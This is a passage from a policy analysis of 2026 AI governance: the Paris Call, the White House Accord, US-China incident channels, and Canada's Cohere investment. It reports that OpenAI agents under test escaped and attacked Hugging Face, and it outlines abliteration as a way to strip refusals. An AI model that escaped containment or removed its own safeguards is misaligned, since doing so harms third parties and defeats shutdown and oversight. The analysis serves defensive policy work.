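Supporters of the Call can answer that the last point is a reason to build a verification system, which is one of the tasks they propose for the new institution. They can also point out that the effects of a failure cross borders, which Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave as his reason for signing. The June directive protected Americans first, by cutting off foreigners, so other countries cannot rely on controls that the United States designs for its own security.

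Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). He signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

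The accord has a clear advantage over the Call because the companies training the models signed it. An external auditor is also more than most of them had promised in Seoul. However, an audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had planned, even if those tests could not detect the model's most dangerous abilities. The accord will be worth more if auditors can examine the models directly and publish their findings.

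The American government has taken part in some international discussions. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined an online meeting on AI risks that Macron held on 9 November, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Macron said the participants had promised to improve independent evaluation and the sharing of warnings. The United States nevertheless did not sign the Paris Call.

### China and the US-China dialogue

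China is more open to international oversight, at least in principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within the UN framework, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. China still did not sign the Call, although the leaders wanted UN members to create the new institution. Supporting oversight in principle requires little of China until someone proposes inspecting a Chinese developer.

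American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, the day before the launch of the Call. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met later that week. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

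The channel could be valuable even if the dialogue never produces a rule. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face. If agents under test at an American company escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see a sophisticated attack coming from American computers and could easily mistake it for an act of the American government. A quick message explaining what had happened, with enough technical detail to help stop the agents, might prevent retaliation. This would work only if the company had noticed the escape and told the American government, and if Chinese officials believed the explanation.

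Such a channel deals with the consequences of an accident. It does not require either country's developers to contain their agents better, though repeated incidents might push the two governments to discuss that.

The table compares the four texts.

| | New Delhi declaration, February | Call for Control, September | US–China dialogue, September | White House Accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
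| Who agreed | 86 countries and two international organisations | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, at launch | The United States and China | President Trump and six companies |
| Main content | Voluntary initiatives, such as joint research | Testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible institution | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee |
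| Who is expected to act | Mainly governments | Companies, governments and UN members | The two governments | The six companies |

### Agreements about supply chains

The American government has been much more willing to cooperate on the materials and equipment behind AI. On 29 October, the day after the online meeting on the Call for Control, Finland signed two agreements with the United States. In one, the two countries plan to support exports of AI hardware, models and software, and in the other, to secure supplies of the minerals that technology companies need. Both are non-binding memoranda and commit neither country to spending money, according to MeriTalk's *US, Finland Sign Technology, Critical Minerals Agreements*.

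Finland could sign these two agreements without contradicting itself, because a country can want stricter testing of frontier models and also want to sell network equipment and refined minerals to the people who build them. But the agreements would help companies build and sell more AI, whether or not the Call leads to any testing.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is also about securing supply chains, not how models behave. Such agreements can influence which countries have the chips and minerals to build frontier models, but they leave developers free to decide how to train, contain and test those models.

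## The Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies endorsed the same text on frontier AI, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. They had agreed to separate texts in Seoul two years earlier. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people took part in person or by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the American treasury secretary, UN and OECD officials, researchers, and executives from seven AI companies.

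The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That description is generous, since sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, which the Call's signatories cite as groundwork. The Call is new, however, in that governments and companies signed the same text. A minister who thinks OpenAI has fallen short can now point to a promise that both OpenAI and the minister's own government signed. The drawback is that the companies had to accept every word of the text.

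The Call is a political declaration, so it creates no legal duty. The Dutch government published the full text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Call contains three commitments, and some of the wording under them is much firmer than the rest.

### A common way to test models

First, the signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would build on existing ones and use shared technical standards and tests. The signatories want it to focus on misuse, especially for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want it to cover models that act more independently or pursue aims their developers did not intend. The international network of AI safety institutes could help make methods and results comparable.

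The signatories do not return to the risk thresholds that ministers had planned to work on in Seoul. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Call sets no shared risk limits. Two institutes could therefore agree that a model gives a novice serious help with a weapon, but have no common standard for deciding whether its developer may release it.

The plan to publish test results is more concrete. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository "could encompass" methods for red teaming, benchmarks, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

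A standard format would let readers compare developers' test results. Suppose two developers test whether their models help with a biological weapon. One reports "limited uplift", and the other reports that its model answered 40 per cent of the questions in a test of its own design. A common format could require both to state which test they used, whether the model's safeguards were on, how many attempts it had and who scored the answers. Global News expects the repository to clarify the cryptic warnings that AI companies often issue about their own models.

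The word "non-sensitive" is the weak point, because the signatories do not say who decides what is sensitive. The most alarming results are also the ones there is most reason to keep secret. Publishing the score and withholding the method would be a sensible compromise, but the Call does not settle this. It also does not require anybody to run a particular test, and it sets no date for the repository.

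### Strict compliance with standards that may not exist

The second commitment makes each actor responsible according to its role. It contains the strongest pledge in the Call, which is not qualified by "as appropriate". The signatories promise to "ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that each country's competent authorities have set or recognised. They say these authorities will oversee compliance across the model lifecycle, with credible and independent evaluation by third parties.

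The next sentence, the only one in the Call that mentions design, states that clear incentives "can be used to encourage prioritization of safety and security from the design ...". The phrase "can be used" permits what every government could already do. The signatories do not say who would provide the incentives, what they would be, or which developers would receive them. A company could also claim to prioritise safety by listing it first in a planning document.

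Governments could still use incentives to influence design. They could buy models only from developers that filter hazardous material out of their training data, or that train and test on isolated computers. Global News reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which signed the Call. A government investing that much could ask for substantial design commitments in return.

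Liability may be the strongest incentive, because a developer that had to pay for the damage its agents caused would have a financial reason to contain them properly. In the Paris Call, the policy makers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. ABC Color reports this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, which is firmer than the signed text. The policy makers also want to give AI companies legal certainty. Full liability and a low cap on liability would both provide that, but only full liability would give developers much reason to change their designs.

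The pledge of strict compliance could do more for design than the sentence on incentives, because it covers the AI lifecycle, including design and training. If a national authority set a standard for training data or containment, the signatories would have promised to ensure compliance with it. But in a country with no standard for frontier models, a company can keep the promise without changing anything.

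Where a law already makes a standard binding, the pledge adds only the company's promise to obey it. The pledge adds most where an authority has recognised a standard that no law enforces. EN 304 223, the European standard on AI security, could be an example. If the British government formally recognised it for frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised to comply strictly with provisions that are otherwise voluntary. Governments could quickly strengthen a voluntary standard this way, though EN 304 223 covers only security and the Call does not oblige any government to recognise it.

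The signatory countries are in very different positions. France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU, where the AI Act makes Brussels responsible for supervising frontier models, as Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports. Their main competent authority is therefore European, although the signatories wrote "national". The Élysée's list of participants included no EU officials, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU. A reasonable reader would count the EU AI Office as a competent authority, but the drafters could easily have made this clear.

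Canada has less to apply. When reporters asked its AI minister, Evan Solomon, in September whether the country was leading international work on AI safety, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Such rules might protect chatbot users but would not necessarily cover a model during training. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reports. "Strict compliance" could therefore mean something different in each country.

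It is also unclear which country's standards a company has promised to follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the American government did not sign. If the pledge covers only a company's home country, it requires little of them until American authorities set or recognise a standard. If it covers every country where people use their models, Finland could set a standard for a model trained in California. The companies would probably reply that they follow local law wherever they operate, which is a much smaller promise.

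In the Call, no government committed to writing a standard or passing a law, so nobody could accuse one of breaking its word by doing neither. A defender of the Call could argue that the signatories implicitly promised to create standards, because governments cannot ensure compliance with standards that do not exist. The signatories' stated consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" supports this reading, and it is probably what some of them hoped for.

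### What the frontier developers promised

The Call then lists separate pledges for developers of frontier models. The table shows the verb in each pledge and the words that limit it.

| Subject | Verb | Qualifiers | What the pledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and risks | "Commit to disclose" | Only "known" risks | Who receives the information, and when |
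| Independent evaluation | Commit to "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | How much access evaluators get, and whether they get it before release |
| Shutdown | "Commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" | When the developer has to use the mechanism |
| Removal of safeguards | "Acknowledge" | "While preserving the benefits of open-weight development" | Whether the developer will do anything |
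| Internal governance | "Recognize the importance"; "committed to working on" | No others | When the work will be finished |

The promise to disclose is fairly firm. ABC Color, which followed the Élysée's communiqué, says developers will inform the public, but the signed text does not mention the public, so a confidential report to a government might be enough. The promise covers only known risks. This is reasonable, because nobody can disclose a danger they have not discovered, but it also means that a developer that tests less has less to disclose.

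The pledge on independent evaluation is so heavily qualified that it requires little. One sentence uses "appropriate" twice. The reference to existing practices is probably the most damaging qualifier, because it allows developers to carry on as before, whether or not they let outsiders test their models. In September, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, and the pledge would not clearly have required it to do otherwise.

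Five of the governments that signed in Paris had also signed the Call for Control, which advocated "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Neither "mandatory" nor "pre-deployment" appears in the Paris Call. The softer wording may have been needed to get the companies to sign. It is still an improvement on Seoul, where the companies promised only to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". The pledge of strict compliance refers to third-party evaluation without qualification, but a company that wanted to refuse evaluators access would cite the narrower promise.

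In the best of the pledges, developers commit to implement "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and they accept that this covers training and internal use. Ministers in Seoul had limited their plans for risk management to models that were commercially or publicly available. The Paris wording also covers models that are still being tested, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

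Engineers call a device fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. Train air brakes, for example, apply themselves when the pressure drops. A fail-safe training run would stop automatically if the monitoring system lost contact with it, or if a model opened a connection to an outside network. An ordinary off switch works only if somebody notices the problem and presses it. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to learn that its agents were probably responsible, so an off switch alone would have been pressed too late.

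The Call weakens this promise in the brackets that follow, which give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. A developer could argue that a system for restricting a model's access to tools already meets the promise. The phrase "within their control" excludes stolen weights, published weights and any copy of a model that has reached somebody else's computer. Some such limit is unavoidable, since a developer cannot switch off a machine it has no access to, but these are also cases where a shutdown could matter most. The Call also does not specify what should trigger a shutdown, so a developer could build an excellent shutdown system and decide not to use it when a test goes badly.

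The developers recognise the importance of internal governance rules that "must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities, thorough internal red teaming and reporting lines that protect researchers. Despite the word "must", this wording only recognises that such rules are important. The companies are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with clear responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight. Real-time monitoring might have revealed the July attack while it was happening, so a plain promise to do it would have been worth more than the rest of the governance commitments.

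### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Several signatories have a direct interest in such models. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, have published weights for some of their models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models.

The developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove or bypass a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", a way of stopping a model from refusing requests. Someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that accompanies a refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. The edited model keeps its knowledge but refuses far fewer harmful requests.

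The Call names the technique, which is unusually specific for a political declaration, but the developers promise nothing about it. They only acknowledge the importance of addressing the risk while preserving the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety.

The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could have made a useful pledge to filter hazardous biology out of the training data before publishing a model's weights, since abliteration cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. Such a pledge would have brought design into the part of the Call where it matters most, because design is the developer's only control over a downloaded copy.

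### Warnings and whistleblowers

Under the third commitment, policy makers, researchers and developers are to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. They see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in sharing "timely information" about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and signs that serious harm may follow. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other.

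A reporting system depends on how incidents are classified. Suppose an agent under test reaches the open internet, reads a public web page and stops. Without a shared definition, one developer might record a minor fault in the test environment and warn no one, while another might record a loss of control and warn others. The signatories' interest in early signs of harm is also welcome, because other developers can learn from a near miss before anyone gets hurt.

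The signatories use weaker verbs later in the sentence, where they "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. The call sets no deadline for reporting an incident. A company that took a month to tell a government about an escape would struggle to describe its information as timely, but nobody is responsible for telling the company that it reported too late.

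Policy makers make a much firmer promise to whistleblowers. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels could be valuable because a developer's staff are usually the first to know that a test has gone wrong or that managers have ignored a result. Governments can also set up the channels without a company's consent.

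The promise covers people who have "reasonable grounds" and whose concerns are about "systemic risks". The first condition is fair, but the Call does not define "systemic risks", so an engineer who worries about one badly isolated test environment could not be sure that it counts. A confidential channel also does not protect anyone from dismissal unless employment law does. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. The Finnish government could take a call from an engineer in San Francisco but could not stop the engineer's employer from retaliating. The companies could have closed this gap by promising not to punish staff who contact a foreign government, though they might reasonably worry about trade secrets.

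### Different versions and different lists

The French, Dutch and Canadian governments published slightly different versions. In the English text of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch page has the same words, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification".

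The word "verification" is more likely missing from Canada's version for a clerical reason than because Canada had reservations about checking that promises are kept. Judging by the time stamps, Canada published its page almost an hour before the Élysée did and may have used an earlier draft. Canada had also signed the Call for Control, which proposes an institution that could "enable verification". The omission makes little practical difference, because none of the three commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

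The lists of signatories differ more.

| | Canadian page, 9 November | Dutch page, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |
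| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Dutch list, last changed on the morning of 10 November, is the latest of these and has nine governments and nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open and the list "is being updated". That explains the three extra governments, but not the disappearance of Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake. Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November.

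The Dutch list includes all the national leaders who took part in the meeting. Britain signed, although in February 2025 it and the United States had declined to sign a separate text, the declaration of the Paris AI summit (DW, 2025). The United States did not join the November call either. In September, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija.

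China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit. Neither list includes Amazon, Nvidia, xAI or any Chinese developer. Of the twelve companies that METR counted as having a safety framework, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Call. Mistral AI also signed, although METR had found no framework from it by December 2025, more than a year and a half after it promised one in Seoul.

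Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the European Commission. Several companies that signed do not train large general-purpose models. Synthesia, for example, makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters. The Paris Call does not define a frontier model, so such a company can sign the pledges for frontier developers without expecting any of them to apply to it.

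### Whether a voluntary text can work

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the statement, but that it has no regulators to follow it up. Without them, he said, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also said that the Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc.

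Company pledges have led to published safety frameworks and some disclosure, so "never" is too strong, even if the record is patchy. But writing a document is much easier for a company than delaying a release or giving a critical evaluator access to an unfinished model, and Martin-Bariteau's argument is convincing for these harder promises. Under the Call, nobody collects evidence on whether the signatories have kept their promises, and they have not agreed to meet again to compare progress. The Financial Stability Board cannot force its members to do anything, yet it has them review one another. The Call's signatories could have agreed to a similar yearly review without a treaty.

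Macron justified the Call by arguing that the risks are already real and that governments, companies and researchers have to act together. He said he had obtained "commitments from everyone" on independent assessment, sharing alerts and the role of developers, according to the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since the American treasury secretary took part but his government did not sign. The translation also has Macron "holding those who develop models accountable", but his French verb, *responsabiliser*, can mean just making people aware of their responsibilities, which is closer to what the Call does.

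A better argument for the Call than Macron's is that governments may need years to agree a treaty or pass laws, while the companies can build shutdown mechanisms and share warnings now. Signing does not stop a government from regulating later. Carney had called in September for countries to "join forces to ensure adequate regulation", according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*, so he at least did not present voluntary promises as sufficient. SaferAI evidently thought a weak text was better than none, since it also endorsed the Call even though its researchers had led the study that gave the companies' safety frameworks such low marks.

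The risk is that signing the Call may reduce the pressure for a law. A minister who faces questions about regulation can point to the Call, and a company can tell legislators that it has already promised what they want. This depends mostly on what the governments do next, and Libnanews notes that the Élysée's communiqué sets them no timetable or penalties.

Britain has been the most specific about its next steps. At the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute, and on 30 November he opened it to other countries. This fits the Call's first commitment, although Britain might have done it anyway. He also plans to make AI prominent in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. There he will have to persuade the United States and China, the two G20 governments that matter most, neither of which joined the Paris list.

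## Governments that fund and build models together

The governments behind the Paris Call can ask a company to train its models differently, but they cannot require it to without passing a law. A government that pays for a model can write requirements on training data or containment into a contract, which courts can enforce without new legislation, and it can refuse the next payment. Canada moved into this position in October 2026, when it committed to buying a share of Cohere and joined the European Union's supercomputing programme.

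A government that supplies the computing power has even more control, because it can stop a training run by switching off the machines. Its records also show how many chips a run used and for how long, though not what the model learned. A government that owns shares can vote and may get a seat on the board, but other shareholders can outvote it if its stake is small.

Unlike a law, a contract binds only the developer that signs it, and usually only the parties can enforce it. Its terms are often confidential, so the public may never learn that a government waived a safety requirement.

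### The Canada-EU statement and the shared supercomputers

Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future in Montréal on 30 October 2026. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), their leaders promise to work together on the technologies behind AI, including cloud services, computing, data, models and software. They want the cloud and computing infrastructure to be "trusted and sovereign", which concerns who controls it rather than what a model trained on it might do. The same paragraph uses the word "safe" to describe low-carbon energy, not AI.

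The leaders also aim to bring their standards closer, which could eventually include standards for AI security. News' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026) reports no safety requirement for AI models in its summary of the statement. The leaders could add one when they define an "ever-closer association" between Canada and the EU, which they plan to do by their 2027 summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*.

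On the day of the statement, Canada became the 39th country in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools European and national money to buy supercomputers. The network has 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", where researchers and companies can train models. Canadians can now apply for time on JUPITER, a German machine that ranks fifth in the world, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canada's highest-ranked machine is 95th. EuroHPC is also responsible for seven planned "gigafactories", much larger data centres that will be open to Canadian users.

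Clubic reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants to combine this computing power with Canada's AI industry to create competitive and safe AI systems. More computing power makes models more capable, but making them safe takes separate work. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) describes Canada's entry in terms of science, business innovation and Europe's "strategic autonomy".

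EuroHPC already requires users to apply for computing time, so it could also require anyone planning to train a large general-purpose model to submit a data-filtering plan and a list of points where training will pause for tests. Canada could do the same with the public AI supercomputer it is building under an $890 million programme. The government expects to choose the project's lead organisation early in 2027, BetaKit reports, so it can set safety conditions for users before the machine exists.

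### Canada's conditions for Cohere

On 29 October, the day before the joint statement, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney committed his government to buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. The Toronto-based company builds AI systems for businesses and governments and is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Private investors, including Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, are also taking part.

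*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists five commitments that Cohere made in return for the investment.

| Commitment | Amount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create well-paid technical jobs in Canada | At least 1,000 | 2030 |
| Commit money to more computing infrastructure in Canada | At least $1.7 billion | 2030 |
| Stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada | Not applicable | None |
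| Invest in research partnerships and create opportunities for students and graduates | None | None |
| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | None |

The last commitment, on safety, is weak. Cohere promises to "keep working" with the institute, which suggests it already does, so it could comply without changing anything. The purpose of this work is to "champion the safe development and use of advanced AI", which a company can do by sending a speaker to a conference. None of the five commitments requires Cohere to filter its training data, let the institute test a model before release, or stop training at a risk threshold.

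The government also calls Cohere's systems "secure", meaning that customers control where their data is stored and who can see it. This control is useful to a bank or a ministry, but it doesn't protect the model's weights from theft or stop the model from helping with an attack.

Cohere's safety framework came last in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the company has more room for improvement than most developers. The government expects its money to help Cohere develop "far more advanced models". Global News reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls it one of the few companies building frontier AI on a global scale. Because Cohere attracts investment with that claim, it has little basis for objecting to safety conditions meant for frontier developers.

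The payment method is much better than the safety commitment. Canada will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress, including on jobs and investment. The same arrangement could work for safety if there were something specific to measure.

The full contract may contain stronger terms than those on the published list. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company, negotiated the investment, and investors of this size often get rights to information. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment "gives us a seat at the table to control and build this technology", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. If that control extends to safety, Canada should publish the relevant terms, because other governments could copy them.

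Owning shares in Cohere also gives Canada a reason to be lenient, since a delay for safety reasons could reduce their value. Carney said it was "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a related problem in state-owned firms, where managers who expect the state to rescue them have less reason to control costs. Canada had already offered Cohere up to $240 million in 2024, and a minister later promised to make it a national champion. Cohere might reasonably expect the next payment even if it failed a safety check.

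After the investment, Cohere signed the Paris Call, promising to build a fail-safe way to shut down its models. Canada could ask Cohere to add that promise, which is now only political, to their contract before a later payment. Canada would then have a legal remedy if Cohere broke it.

### A joint statement that names safety as a design principle

Canada and Norway have come closer to a shared commitment on design. Their digital ministers met in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 and issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) the following month. It lists possible areas of cooperation, including frontier models that "establish safety and responsibility as a foundational design principle".

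The word "foundational" is stronger than anything on design in the Paris Call. It implies that safety should guide the first decisions about a model, such as what data to use and what behaviour to reward. The principle applies to models the two governments might work on themselves, as well as those of companies they hope to influence.

The commitment containing this phrase is very weak, however. The ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in several "potential areas", and the entry on frontier models begins with "Exploring collaboration", so they could fulfil it by meeting once and deciding not to collaborate. "Collaboration in frontier models" might also mean studying or buying models rather than building one. The ministers set no budget, date or standard, and did not explain what "responsibility" adds to safety.

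On a generous reading, the phrase could mean that Canada and Norway would cooperate only on frontier models that meet the principle. That would give them grounds to reject a project whose developer planned to add safeguards at the end. But they would first have to agree on what the principle requires, because nearly every developer would claim to meet it.

Canada's agreements with Germany treat safety and development as separate subjects. The two countries formed a Digital Alliance in December 2025, and its list of possible work on AI has one item for safety and another for developing and adopting frontier AI, according to AI Governance Tracker. Listing them separately can easily lead to one team building the model and another studying its risks afterwards.

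Canada and Germany followed this with a declaration of intent on AI and a Sovereign Technology Alliance, announced together in Munich on 14 February 2026 (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026)). The alliance is meant to strengthen its members' AI capacity and make them less dependent on foreign technology. Norway and Finland have since explored joining.

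The German declaration contains one promising idea about design, which is possible cooperation on LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Most funding conditions add safeguards to the usual kind of system, but governments that funded this work would be paying for a different kind. No one has yet shown that such a system can be as useful as AI agents.

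Canada and the EU also signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025. They will explore developing advanced models "for the public good", for example to monitor extreme weather, according to Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership*. The phrase describes the models' purpose, but a narrow purpose can also make a model safer. A model trained only on weather data cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, because its training data contains no biology. This is the closest equivalent in AI to Kletz's plant with only a small stock of toxic liquid. However, such a model cannot replace the general-purpose models that governments want to stop buying from abroad.

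### Proposals for shared development

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the strategic case for cooperation among middle powers, countries with some influence but far fewer resources than the United States or China. It argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of technological independence. That is a good reason to share computers and researchers, but not in itself a reason to expect safer models, since an independent developer can skip the same safety measures as a dependent one.

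Many proposals for joint development are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest machines alone. A "CERN for AI" would similarly pool public money, computers and staff. Its supporters disagree about what it should do, and its purpose would determine how it designs for safety.

One version would concentrate on safety research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) describe an AI Safety Project that would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. It could develop methods such as data filtering and share them with every developer. They recognise that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, where they may be most needed. The project would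 also depend on those companies for access to their models.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure international organisation that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member countries would ban such development everywhere else. Without competitors, the organisation could delay training for as long as its safety work required. The proposal depends on the United States and China stopping their own companies' frontier work, which neither government has shown any wish to do. It would also concentrate enormous power in one organisation.

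A CERN for AI would need secrecy rules that CERN itself never needed. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, which suits particle physics. But a laboratory that published the weights of a dangerous model would lose all control over it. A CERN for AI would therefore have to keep its weights secret while publishing its safety methods.

### Whether a public project would worsen the race

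The obvious danger of a joint project is adding another competitor. Companies already argue that they cannot slow down while their rivals continue, and a new frontier laboratory would give them one more rival to cite. It would also create another set of model weights that someone could steal. If the governments promised voters a model to match the American ones by a certain date, the laboratory could face as much pressure to hurry as any company.

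Supporters reply that governments can hold a public builder to stricter rules. It doesn't need to earn a profit, so it can accept a delay that would ruin a start-up. Its funders can also require it to disclose its data filters, test results and accidents, which companies often keep private.

Both arguments depend on how close the project would get to the frontier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Clubic, considers shared computing one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers. He also says that Canada and Europe still depend on the United States, where companies are building computing clusters that each draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. A project far behind the leaders would probably not speed up the race much, but its good behaviour would also put little pressure on them.

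A public project could still be valuable if it ran experiments that companies have little reason to pay for or publish. For example, it could train two large models, identical except that one had hazardous biology filtered out of its training data, and publish the comparison. A company that did this would have to pay for a second expensive model that it could not sell. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison only with small models, so even models well behind the frontier would provide a much better test.

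The argument for public builders applies less well to Cohere. Canada describes its stake as a commercial investment, and the company's other investors want a return. If Canada wants stricter safety rules for Cohere than the market requires, it will have to negotiate them.

### Five requirements and how to check them

Suppose two governments promise a developer $1 billion for a new frontier model, in five payments of $200 million. Each payment depends on a different design requirement, and independent evaluators decide whether the developer has met it.

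1. Before training starts, the developer must filter hazardous biology out of the data. The evaluators could read a random sample, but this would prove little. If they read 3,000 documents and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 documents was hazardous. In a collection of a billion documents, that would still allow nearly a million. A better check is to hide 1,000 hazardous documents in a copy of the unfiltered data, including some in other languages, and count how many the filter catches. The evaluators then record a hash of the approved data, so that they can later check that the developer used the same files.

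2. Training and testing must take place on computers with no route to the internet. The evaluators run a harmless program inside the test environment that tries to reach an outside machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. They repeat the attempt without warning after the developer changes its network. If the governments own the computers, they can disconnect the network themselves.

3. The developer must protect the weights, partly by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte a day can leave, copying them over the network would take almost three years. The evaluators try to send out a dummy file of the same size. They also try to carry out a copy on a disk, because a limit on the network does not stop an employee with a bag.

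4. Training must pause halfway for tests against a risk threshold written into the contract. The evaluators briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text, so that they measure its abilities without its habit of refusing. If it exceeds the threshold, the developer has to change the design before continuing. The computing centre's records show whether training really paused. The contract must also ban training at any other site, or the developer could simply carry on elsewhere.

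5. Before its staff use the model, the developer must install an automatic shutdown. On a day they choose, the evaluators cut the connection to the monitoring system and time how long the model keeps running. The contract could allow 60 seconds. They also check that backup copies stop, since an agent running on a forgotten server would defeat the purpose.

These checks would show whether the developer had kept its promises, but not whether the model was safe. The first, for example, covers only biology. The governments would need to review the requirements for each new model without letting the developer use the review to weaken them.

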